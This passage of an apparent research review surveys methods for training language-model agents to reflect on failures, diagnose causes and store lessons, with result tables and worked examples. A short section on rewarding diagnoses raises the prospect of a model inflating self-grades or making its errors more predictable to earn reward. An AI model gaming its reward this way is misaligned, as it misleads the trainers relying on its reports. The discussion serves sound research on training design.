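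The improvement in first attempts is surprising because the training never rewarded them. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. But a reflection may instead work through the problem again, so that rewarding it also trains the model to solve that kind of problem. The researchers do show a reflection that became shorter and more general after training, but they give only one example.

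The improvement also varied by type of error. On a second task, in which models had to call the right software tool with the right settings, Qwen-2-1.5B chose the wrong tool in 33.9% of cases before training and 21.3% after, but it got the settings wrong in 25.3% of cases both times.

### Experiential Reinforcement Learning

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL), added a way to keep the improvement once the reflection is gone. For each training task x, the method works as follows:

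1. The model makes a first attempt and receives feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is below a threshold, the model writes a reflection. It can see the attempt, the feedback and useful reflections stored from earlier tasks.
3. The model makes a second attempt, y₂, with the task and the reflection in its context.
4. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt, r₂. If that reward is above the threshold, the program stores the reflection.
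5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection.
6. If the second attempt earned any reward, a further update trains the model to produce y₂ from the task alone.

The last step minimises the average of

−log π(y₂ | x), counted only when r₂ > 0

where π(y₂ | x) is the probability that the model gives to the second attempt when it sees only the task. At the end of training, the model should be able to do on its first attempt what it previously needed a reflection to do.

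The researchers tested ERL on Sokoban, on FrozenLake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They did not tell the models the rules of the two games. To keep the computing comparable, ordinary reinforcement learning got ten attempts per task and ERL got five first attempts and five second ones. The final rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

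| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ERL | ERL without stored reflections | ERL without written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
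| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The "+81%" gain in the paper's abstract is one model's rise from 0.06 to 0.87 on Sokoban. About two thirds of that gain remained in the version without written reflections, where the model instead saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better, so much of it came from having a second attempt to learn from rather than from explaining the first. Written reflections still helped in all six settings, and on FrozenLake the Qwen model trained without them did worse than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

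Since the models had to discover the rules of the games, many early failures probably came from missing knowledge. A reflection that identifies which symbol marks a hole supplies a fact the model lacked. That is valuable, but diagnosing this kind of gap is easier than deciding whether a model that has learned the rules has a bad strategy or made a slip.

### Choosing where to retry

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Shi and Chen cited elsewhere in this report) describes a method that restarts an attempt from the turn where the problem first appeared. The model writes a diagnosis that identifies this turn, the root cause and a suggested improvement, then continues from that turn with the diagnosis in its context. For training, the program joins the original beginning to the new ending and leaves out the diagnosis, so the model has to learn to act correctly without it.

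The two versions of the run share everything before the chosen turn, so R³L updates the model only on what comes after. In the 40-step example, a correct diagnosis would keep training from penalizing the first 29 steps. Most attempts at difficult tasks fail, so R³L also triples the advantages of the better attempts to keep the failures from outweighing them. The reported relative gains over other training methods range from 5% to 52% on household tasks, online shopping, science experiments and mathematics.

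A retry partly tests whether the model chose the right turn to restart from. If it restarts after the mistake, the run should fail again. Restarting too early does less harm, though some sound steps may be blamed. A retry is a much weaker test of the stated root cause, because a model might restart from the right turn with the wrong explanation and still succeed.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, also have the model say which skill was at fault. After each run, it grades itself from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of skills and names the turn that decided the outcome for each. A formula then divides the run's reward R among the skills according to their grades g:

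share of skill k = R × (gₖ − 1) / (sum of g − 1 over all skills)

Suppose two runs of a science experiment each earn a reward of 0.4. The first run gathers the right items but misreads the result, so it is graded 5 for gathering and 1 for interpretation. The second does the reverse. Ordinary GRPO would treat the runs as equal. This method divides each run's reward between the two skills, so the first run gets 0.4 for gathering and 0 for interpretation, against an average of 0.2 for each. Training then encourages what the model did around the turn that decided the gathering and discourages what it did around the turn that decided the interpretation.

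The shares always add up to the original reward, so a model can't raise its reward by grading itself generously. But when a run earns 0, which is when a diagnosis would be most useful, the grades have no effect on the shares, although the choice of turns still matters. The method beat ordinary GRPO by 11.5 points on a set of science tasks and 9.8 on FrozenLake, with no clear gain on HotpotQA or long research tasks. It also includes retries and training on successful retries, so the gains can't all be attributed to the grading. A low grade for "interpretation" also doesn't distinguish a model that has the wrong idea of how to interpret results from one that misread a number.

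### Training on explanations alone

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) omit the retry in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models without RL*. An agent tries to fix a software problem, then writes several explanations of its attempt, covering an important decision, the evidence about it, any correction needed and when the lesson would apply. They then train the model to predict the text of these explanations, using the attempt only as context. No reward depends on whether the attempt succeeded.

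On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2% before training and 49.2% after 20 rounds of this method. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 rounds and took several times as long. On a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, the base model scored 23.9% and GRPO 25.3%. The paper gives the new method's score as 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another. A larger 9-billion-parameter model also did better with explanations (58.8%) than with GRPO (55.8%).

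The explanations were just as useful when the model did not know whether its attempt had passed the final tests. That version also scored 49.2%. Light and colleagues suggest that the attempt already contained enough evidence, such as the results of tests the agent had run itself.

They also trained on single problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. GRPO can't learn from such a problem because there is no successful attempt to compare the failures with. With explanations, the success rate reached 1.75% on one problem and 3.29% on another. The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because a model with a 1.75% success rate from the start would fail all 64 attempts about 32% of the time, and one with a 3.29% success rate would do so about 12% of the time.

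The content of the explanations affects later behaviour. When the researchers asked for explanations of how a successful attempt could have been more direct, the trained model took 13.1% fewer turns. In another test, they doubled the weight of different parts of the explanations in a single round of training. Emphasising evidence or corrections specific to the task raised success on the training problems from 50.6% to about 54%, and both did better than emphasising reusable lessons.

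If true explanations can change behaviour in this way, false ones presumably can too, and the method doesn't filter them out. Light and colleagues warn that it could reinforce mistaken explanations. The overall gain suggests that the explanations did more good than harm on these tasks, but many of them could still have been wrong.

### When the retry succeeds by luck

Methods that use a retry at least test the reflection to some extent, but a retry after a slip will often succeed even if the reflection is wrong. For example, a solver might slip on 52 − 27, attribute the error to its borrowing method, then try again and get 25. The reflection would receive the full reward even though it was false.

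Agents often succeed on a second try without reflecting on their failure. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gave an agent a second try at 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs. A fresh attempt fixed 29.8% of them, and a retry with a reflection fixed about seven percentage points more, so roughly four in five of the successes after a reflection might have happened without it. In *DecompGym* (2026), where agents design algorithms for planning problems, one retry with a reflection solved 94 of 119 failed tasks, compared with 67 for a fresh attempt. The agents that reflected could also see their earlier program, so the reflection may account for only part of the difference. *VRL-Bench* (2026) found that an agent with no memory of its failures went from 36% to 50% on a set of questions by trying again.

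If a reflection earns a reward whenever the retry succeeds, training could reward mostly false diagnoses. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks, 70 through slips and 30 through a wrong method, and always blames its method. If 80% of retries after a slip succeed, and the reflection leads to success on half of the method errors, training rewards 56 false diagnoses and 15 correct ones. About 79% of the rewarded diagnoses would be false.

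The harm depends on how the training uses the reward. Bensal and colleagues use GRPO, which compares several reflections on the same failure. If a slip goes away on 80% of retries whatever the model wrote, true and false reflections on it earn the same average reward, and their advantages cancel out over many comparisons. Luck therefore adds noise but favours neither true nor false diagnoses, so the training doesn't teach the model to recognise a slip. This could matter a great deal, because Bensal and colleagues note that their training failures can include tasks the model gets right 80% of the time.

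Training that copies or stores reflections whenever a retry succeeds lacks even that protection. R³L trains the model to imitate diagnoses that preceded a better second attempt, and in the invented example most of those diagnoses would be false. ERL uses a similar criterion to store reflections, which the model draws on when writing later ones. ERL's developers suggest that inaccuracies in the stored reflections may explain why the Olmo model did better on Sokoban without the memory.

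One remedy would be to subtract the success rate of fresh attempts at the same task, much as ReplayRCA subtracts the success rate after the agent's original action. That would help a program select which reflections to copy or store. It would not change GRPO's comparison within a group, because the same amount would be subtracted from the score of every reflection on the same failure.

Lucky retries do not harm the other part of ERL, which trains the model to produce the successful second attempt directly, because a correct solution is worth imitating even if the model reached it after a false diagnosis. This may be why these methods improve performance even though no one knows how accurate the reflections are.

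### Training on named causes

In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a diagnosis to choose what the model works on next. A challenger model writes mathematics questions and a solver model answers them. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. A third model then compares an attempt that reached that answer with one that didn't, finds the first point where their reasoning differs, and describes the cause without the details of the question.

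In one case, the solver was given the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Two attempts derived x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. The diagnosis was that the solver had failed to check which values are allowed after an algebraic step. The challenger then wrote new questions that required the same check, such as finding the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring gives 3 and −2, but only 3 satisfies the original equation. The solver answered 1 in an earlier attempt at this question and correctly answered 3 in a later one.

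The program counts how often each cause recurs and gives the solver more practice on the frequent ones. It stops targeting a cause once the solver's answers to related questions agree at least 70% of the time on average, and resumes if new failures appear. Counting should direct most of the practice towards recurring errors, since a one-off slip adds only one to a count, but it does not distinguish a wrong method from a recurring slip. The solver in the example might not have learned to check its solutions, or might have learned to but often skip the check.

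After this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for a similar method without diagnoses. The new method reached 69.5% when none of its questions targeted a diagnosed cause and 70.1% when all of them did, so a mixture worked best. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnosing model with a 235-billion-parameter one added only a point. Either the small model's diagnoses were already good enough, or the training does not depend much on their precision.

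Agreement is also a poor substitute for correctness. On 200 questions with human-checked answers, the solver's most common answer was right 75% of the time after five rounds. So the system probably counted some correct attempts as failures, and the diagnosing model would have explained mistakes that never happened. The solver also never learns to diagnose mistakes, because a separate model with fixed weights does that.

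Other researchers have built training data around types of error. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes two 2025 studies that used a language model to sort mathematical errors into eight or twelve classes, then created training examples for each class. Both improved performance. Yoshida and colleagues examined 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B had failed and defined 21 finer classes by hand, but they used the results to write a better prompt and did no training.

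Their counts suggest that such classes only partly separate wrong methods from slips. Wrong calculations (61) and copying the wrong value into the final answer (37) look mostly like slips, while misremembered theorems (19) and unsuitable strategies (18) look more like method errors. But errors in the largest class (77), applying a theorem that did not fit the situation or mishandling its conclusion, could be either. The researchers had only one attempt per problem, at temperature 0, so they could not see which errors would recur. Training examples built from such a mixed class would probably teach the rule to models that already knew it as well as to models that did not.

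In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) created robot failures themselves so that they would not have to guess the causes. They replayed one part of a successful simulator run with one thing changed. For instance, they might position the gripper too high, so that it closed above the object. They kept only failures whose cause was visible in the record and from which the robot could recover. The model then learned to state whether the step had succeeded, what had caused any failure, which part of the task to do next, and how to do it.

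Training raised the share of causes the model identified in new failures of the same kinds from 13.6% to 58.2% for navigation and from 18.7% to 54.6% for handling objects. GPT-5.5 scored 39.8% and 43.2%. The researchers then tested the trained model on EB-ALFRED, a separate set of household planning tasks, without asking it to diagnose anything. Its average success rate across the six groups of tasks rose from 30% to 66%. However, the training also included detailed plans for recovering from each failure, and practice with those plans could have produced much of the gain even without the named causes.

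One comparison in the study shows that training can improve a model's performance without improving its diagnoses of its mistakes. After the first stage of training, the researchers continued training one version with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded its response as a whole. Its average on EB-ALFRED rose from 57% to 63%, but its accuracy at naming causes fell by about two points on both kinds of task. That fall is small and could be due to chance.

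### Learning across attempts

Meta-learning trains a model to get better at learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that perform well on a set of tasks. Meta-learning looks for weights from which the model can improve quickly when it meets a new task, and it practises this on many tasks. There are two loops:

- Inner loop: on task i, the model starts with weights θ, gains some experience and becomes an adapted model, φᵢ.
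- Outer loop: training adjusts θ so that the adapted models φᵢ perform as well as possible, averaged over all the tasks.

Two methods that predate language agents adapt in different ways. In MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, the inner loop is a small amount of ordinary training. One step of size α changes the weights from θ to φᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the error on task i and ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which that error rises fastest. The outer loop then adjusts θ to reduce the sum of the errors after that step, Lᵢ(φᵢ). In RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the weights stay fixed during a task, and the network adapts by keeping a memory of what has happened so far.

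Language models can use their context as that memory. In the 2025 study by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, a method called LaMer gives an agent up to three attempts at each training task, with a reflection after each failure. It credits every attempt with part of the reward for later ones. If the three attempts earn r₁, r₂ and r₃, the first is worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

where γ is usually 0.6. If the agent fails once and then succeeds, its first attempt is worth 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give that attempt 0. The agent can therefore afford to fail in an informative way, and the training also rewards each reflection according to the attempt that follows it.

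The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the same number of attempts under both methods. The table compares LaMer with the strongest of the ordinary methods, as the percentage of tasks solved:

| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

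On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. LaMer worked better when the agent kept only its reflections than when it also kept full records of its attempts, perhaps because the reflections were shorter and more focused.

Every attempt at a task starts from the same position, which makes these gains harder to interpret. In Minesweeper, an agent that hits a mine can do better on the same board by remembering where the mine was, without correcting its general method. A test on new types of household task is more informative. After training on four other types, the LaMer agent succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Something about how the agent explores or adapts seems to carry over to new tasks, though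 the result does not show that the agent identifies the right causes in its reflections.

*Meta-TTL* (2026) divides the work between two agents. One attempts a task several times, and after each attempt the other reads the record and rewrites the first agent's instructions. Only these instructions carry over to the next attempt. Across tasks, the method improves the prompt that tells the second agent how to learn from the record. The instructions can state a diagnosis openly, but they are still judged by later success on the same task.

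### Rewarding the verdict itself

None of these methods rewards a model for correctly identifying whether a failure came from a wrong method or a slip. Pan and colleagues come closest because they train on failures whose causes are known in advance, but they do not sort those causes into wrong methods and slips. Each failure also begins with a single change to a successful run, so it does not reveal a wrong rule that the model holds. Any sketch of what a direct reward would need is inference, since none of these studies has tried one.

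Training a model to judge whether its mistake came from a wrong method or a slip mainly requires a reliable answer to check that judgment against. Suppose a model writes 52 − 27 = 35, then gives the probability that its method was wrong and its best guess at the rule it followed. The trainers could give a frozen copy of the model 20 fresh attempts each at 53 − 27 and 81 − 38. If nearly all the answers are 36 and 53, the model borrows without reducing the tens digit. If nearly all are 26 and 43, the original error was probably a slip. Mixed results would need a label between the two. To recognise a recurring slip, the trainers would also have to test the same calculation inside an unrelated problem.

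The copy has to be frozen for two reasons. Training might remove the fault before anyone could test for it. A model rewarded for predicting its own errors might also learn to make more predictable errors, much as the self-grading model in the study by Terzolo and colleagues might have inflated its grades if they had affected its reward.

The scoring must not reward a model for always giving the more common verdict. If 30% of failures are method errors, a model that always outputs "slip" is right 70% of the time. A penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated probability of a method error and the truth (1 for a method error, 0 for a slip) would fix this. A model that always outputs 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.21, so the reward could be 0.21 minus the penalty, which would make that model's average reward zero. A model that outputs 0.9 would get a reward of 0.20 if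 the method was wrong and -0.60 if the failure was a slip.

Trainers could get cheaper and more certain labels by planting faults themselves. They could teach one copy of a model a known wrong method, and change a single step in another copy's work to imitate a slip. But the diagnosing model might learn to recognise planted faults and remain poor at diagnosing natural ones, so the test set should contain only natural failures.

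For subtraction, 40 extra attempts per failure take almost no compute. For an agent that works for hours on each task, they would take a great deal, and trainers might have to accept fewer attempts and less certain labels. Trainers would also need to check that the verdict affects what the model does next. On held-out tasks, a model that had learned the distinction should retry or check its work after a slip and change its procedure after a method error.

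## Why fixes drawn from one failure often do not transfer

Most people who run an agent cannot retrain its model, so they have to store its lessons outside the weights. Three recent systems do this in different ways. In ReasoningBank, the model writes short pieces of advice after each task, and the program retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new task. In SkillOpt, the model edits a document of instructions, called a skill, after each batch of tasks. The program accepts an edit only if the agent then does better on a separate set of validation tasks. Evo-Harness changes the harness, the software around the model, by adding general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task.

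A lesson stored in any of these ways may help the agent redo the original task but not help it with the next one. The finance agent's new rules, for example, made little difference on new questions. A much larger experiment has since found a similar gap.

### Learning from failures alone

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the three systems with ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though not every model ran with every system. The tasks were text-based household chores (ALFWorld), customer service (τ²-Bench), online shopping (WebShop) and work on four realistic websites (WebArena).

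For each model, the researchers ran each candidate task three times and kept those that the model failed every time. The agent started with no stored lessons and worked through these tasks in order. After a failure it could add or revise lessons, but after an occasional success it moved on. It never saw a score, a correct answer or an explanation from the verifier. The researchers also didn't tell it that every run it reviewed had failed, so it had to work that out from the trace.

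The researchers measured two things. To measure repair, they gave the agent one more attempt at a failed task just after it had updated its lessons. To measure transfer, they froze the lessons and ran the agent on a fixed set of held-out tasks. On the four websites, repair succeeded between 3.5% and 15.4% of the time, but most agents finished with a held-out score no higher than the one they started with. These are some of the results on held-out tasks:

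| Model and storage | Environment | No lessons | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, notes | Reddit-style forum | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, notes | Reddit-style forum | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, notes | Shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, skill | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, skill | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

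The forum had only 27 held-out tasks, so the drop in the second row is from 15 successes to 13, which could easily be chance. The last row shows that a large gain is possible, but few other combinations came close. More experience did not close the gap. When the researchers gave three of the models 800 household tasks each, Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness got worse on held-out tasks and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off, though both repaired some of the tasks they had failed.

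The repair rates may overstate how much the lessons help, because some retries succeed by luck even after several failures, and the main experiment did not include a plain retry for comparison.

Choosing tasks that the model had failed three times should have excluded most one-off slips, so the poor transfer is unlikely to come mainly from agents writing rules about such slips. The errors were mostly recurring ones, which ought to be the best source of general lessons.

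### Three breaks in the chain

Using a failure to improve later work takes several steps, and three of them can go wrong. Suppose a solver borrows without reducing the tens digit and writes 52 − 27 = 35.

- **Wrong diagnosis.** The solver decides that it misread the 7 and stores advice to read digits carefully.
- **Bad generalisation.** The solver finds the real cause but stores "in 52 − 27, change the 5 to a 4", which is too narrow, or "always reduce the tens digit", which is too broad.
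- **Unused lesson.** The solver stores "after borrowing, reduce the digit you borrowed from" and still writes 53 − 27 = 36.

Zhao and colleagues had three annotators trace how agents turned failed runs into lessons. They looked for four faults. "False success" means that the agent credited something that had contributed to the failure. "Misattribution" means that it missed the real cause or made one up. "Distortion" means that an observation lost its conditions or gained unwarranted certainty when it became a lesson. "Harmful guidance" means that a wrong judgement became an instruction likely to cause more failures. With Evo-Harness, the percentages of reviewed updates that had each fault were:

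| Environment | Model | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3.5-27B | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.7 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 23.0 |

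One update can have several faults, so the percentages in a row can't be added. GPT-5.6 Sol usually did better than Qwen, but it still misattributed the failure in a quarter to two fifths of its updates. Qwen did worst when it kept notes, misattributing the failure in 46.5% of updates on ALFWorld and 53.2% on τ²-Bench.

False success and misattribution are both wrong diagnoses. In one household task, the agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp within 30 steps. It spent the first 20 searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent praised the search as systematic and recommended finishing one type of container before starting another, which was the habit that had used up its steps.

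Distortion means generalising badly from a failure. In WebShop, an agent on a results page must click "Back to Search" before it can start a new search. One agent broke this rule, got an error and correctly worked out why. But it stored the lesson that the next action on a results page must be "Back to Search", which would prevent any agent that obeyed it from opening a product.

Either break can lead to harmful guidance. After failing one phone-support task, an agent made a rule to transfer customers to a human once three explanations had not worked. In a later task, it was about to guide a customer through a setting when it recalled the rule and transferred the call instead, with repairs still untried. In another task, the agent confused the customer by telling them to look for menu items that did not exist, then used that confusion as grounds for a transfer. The researchers did not rerun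 these tasks without the rule, so they can't be sure the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

One test of how much the faulty lessons mattered kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct. It covered Qwen3.5-27B with notes in two environments and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness in three. The agents then repaired slightly more of their old tasks in all five cases. On held-out tasks, however, their final scores were no higher than with no lessons in four of the five.

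So wrong diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the other two breaks, because a correct lesson can still be useless on a new task. The researchers read the verified lessons and found them still tied to the steps and conditions of the original task. That makes it more likely that the lessons were too narrow than that the agents ignored good general ones.

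### What successful examples add

Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B more feedback on its failures in two ways. Both improved held-out scores somewhat, but less than one would expect if agents mainly lacked information about what went wrong. In one version, the agent saw the verifier's full report, which in customer service could list the exact actions it should have taken, down to the street address it should have entered. In the other, it could go back into the environment for ten more turns to investigate the failure. Extending the investigation to 20 turns added little.

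Learning from successful runs helped more than learning from failures. With notes or skills, it gave the highest final scores on all four websites, and it also did better on household tasks and customer service. Learning from a mixture of the two usually gave scores in between. The researchers suggest that a successful run shows which actions work and how they fit together, while a failed run leaves the agent to invent the correct procedure. Even with a list of missing actions, the agent still has to work out how it could have known to take them.

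The comparison does not separate outcome from difficulty, because the successful runs came from tasks the model had passed in all three attempts and the failed runs from tasks it had failed in all three. Easy tasks may simply have more in common with the held-out set, which was not filtered for difficulty. A fairer test would compare lessons from successes and failures on the same tasks.

Lessons from success are also limited. They may help a solver that sometimes borrows correctly to do so more often, but a solver that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger has no correct borrowing to learn from. It would need outside help, or would have to discover borrowing by chance.

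### Agents that endorse their own errors

The praise for the drawer search is an example of what *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes an error and then recommends it in a lesson. In the paper's example, an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for booking changes. An agent tries to pay with one, is refused, and concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder the steps and try the forbidden payment again.

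One study compared several ways of writing lessons on customer-service tasks for a shop, using tasks with at least one failed run. Annotators found that 22% of the lessons endorsed an error when an agent reflected on a single run of its own, and 11% did when one model compared four of its own runs at each task. The rate was 5% with the study's own method, in which two different models each attempt the task twice and a third model compares all four runs and proposes lessons. The program stores a lesson only if the first two models both vote for it.

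In one test, 80% of the proposed lessons were correct. Requiring both votes raised this to 96.5% of the lessons kept. It removed 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

Better lessons did transfer. The researchers split the airline, shop and telecom tasks in half, wrote lessons from one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. The same model, MiniMax-M2.1, attempted all the test tasks:

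| Source of lessons | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 76.4% |
| Reflection on one run | 76.5% |
| One model comparing four runs | 81.1% |
| Different models, with a vote | 85.1% |

Reflecting on one run added almost nothing, much as in the experiment with failures alone. The gains came from comparing several runs, some of them successful. Part of the last gain may also come from knowledge the two other models had and MiniMax lacked. On shop tasks the agents had seen before, the method scored 86.6% with MiniMax in every role and 88.6% with different models.

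Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a bad lesson changes what an agent does. They picked held-out shop tasks for which the program had retrieved a lesson that endorsed an error, then did 60 runs with that lesson, 60 without it and 60 with a corrected version. The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the bad lesson, 30% without it and 20% with the corrected version. Its success rates were 40%, 55% and 65%, respectively. The cases were hand-picked, and each set of 60 runs may include several attempts at the same task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

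This kind of swap is also the most direct way to detect an unused lesson, because if removing a sound lesson changes nothing, the agent was probably not using it. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 study, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, which ran such interventions and found that agents may ignore or misinterpret condensed lessons. Agents evidently follow some stored advice closely, including bad advice, and ignore other advice. It would be useful to know which features of a lesson determine whether agents follow it.

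### Notes that get worse with rewriting

A good lesson can also get worse as a model revises its notes. Many systems have the model do this after each task or batch, so that each version builds on the last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to learn from, so it didn't need to diagnose any failures.

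The researchers used 33 puzzles that the model had solved before without notes. Over ten runs, it solved an average of 58.5% of them without notes, 55.1% after one pass of writing notes about those same puzzles, and 38.5% after ten passes. After the tenth pass, the model failed to solve 13 of the 33 puzzles in any run. Some of those losses would have happened anyway, because the researchers had chosen puzzles the model had already solved. But this selection can't explain the fall from 55.1% after the first pass to 38.5% after the tenth.

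On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, notes written from all the solutions at once did no harm, even after 50 further rounds, while notes updated after each puzzle cut accuracy from 100% to 53% by the tenth round. The information was the same, so the repeated updating must have done the damage. A further experiment restricted what the model could do at each update:

| Method of updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
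| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add new notes while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add new notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep records of the puzzles and write no notes | 76.6% |

Hiding the old notes made a large difference, which suggests that early mistakes influence how a model interprets later experience. Models also merged puzzles of different types into one lesson and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Both are bad generalisations, and each rewrite gives the model another chance to make one.

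Stronger models had the problem too. Four of them managed their own notes over 400 steps and could inspect, revise and delete them freely. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points lower. The peaks are partly luck because each is the best of several measurements, but two of the four models finished below their starting point.

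Keeping the original records is the simplest protection. In ALFWorld, putting full records in the context raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 54% to 90%, while four ways of condensing them into notes gave scores between 58% and 85%. Accumulated records would eventually overflow the context. Zhang and colleagues recommend condensing them only occasionally and keeping the evidence, so that someone can check a lesson against the runs behind it.

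### Reflection compared with a plain retry

Even on the task that produced it, a reflection can be worse than nothing. The designers of *VRL-Bench* gave agents up to six attempts at a task, either starting fresh each time or carrying reflections forward as Reflexion does. Both versions shared the same failed first attempt. The tasks were WebShop purchases and MiniWoB, a set of small exercises in using web pages. The designers also tested a method of their own, VEX². The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts:

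| Environment | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 61 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 56 |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 58 |

Reflexion beat a plain retry in four of the six settings and lost in the other two, both with GLM. Its 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 8 to 25). MiniWoB required a small amount of transfer because each attempt used a new version of the exercise, and Reflexion's effect there ranged from −1.3 to +3.4 points.

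The losses may occur partly because a reflection commits the agent to one explanation of its failure. *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) describes this as a common problem. The model that failed also writes the reflections, and over several attempts they tend to repeat the same explanation. If that explanation is wrong, the agent keeps returning to it, while a fresh attempt might find something better by chance.

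An experiment in *VRL-Bench* supports this. An agent wrote a reflection after each failure, but the program sometimes hid its reflections from the next attempt. On 134 household tasks, the agent solved 76.1% within six attempts when it always saw its reflections, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the program hid them a quarter of the time. The first two totals are close, but the agent solved 15 tasks with reflections that it missed without them, and the reverse was true for 13 others.

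VEX² is designed to get both benefits. After a failure, a model lists several approaches and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one case, an agent had bought the wrong make-up foundation, though in the right shade. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to finding a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the first product's options and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat a plain retry in all six settings, although the two gains with GLM could be due to chance.

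Shen and colleagues look for other explanations in other tasks. Their system stores failures the model later fixed and failures it never fixed. For a new problem, it retrieves one of each from similar tasks, and a specially trained copy of the model uses them to predict how an attempt might go wrong. Each new attempt gets predictions based on different cases. Shen and colleagues report that the system, tested with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, got better results than Reflexion and two other memory methods on mathematics, code and questions that require several facts.

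### Sorting causes before storing anything

None of these systems checks whether a failure warrants a general lesson. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *PreFlect*, which keeps only planning errors. They ran an agent built on GPT-4.1 three times on each of 100 research questions and selected the 32 with both successes and failures. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the runs and described errors that a better plan would have avoided. Its instructions for merging these descriptions into a list were to skip errors in execution or observation.

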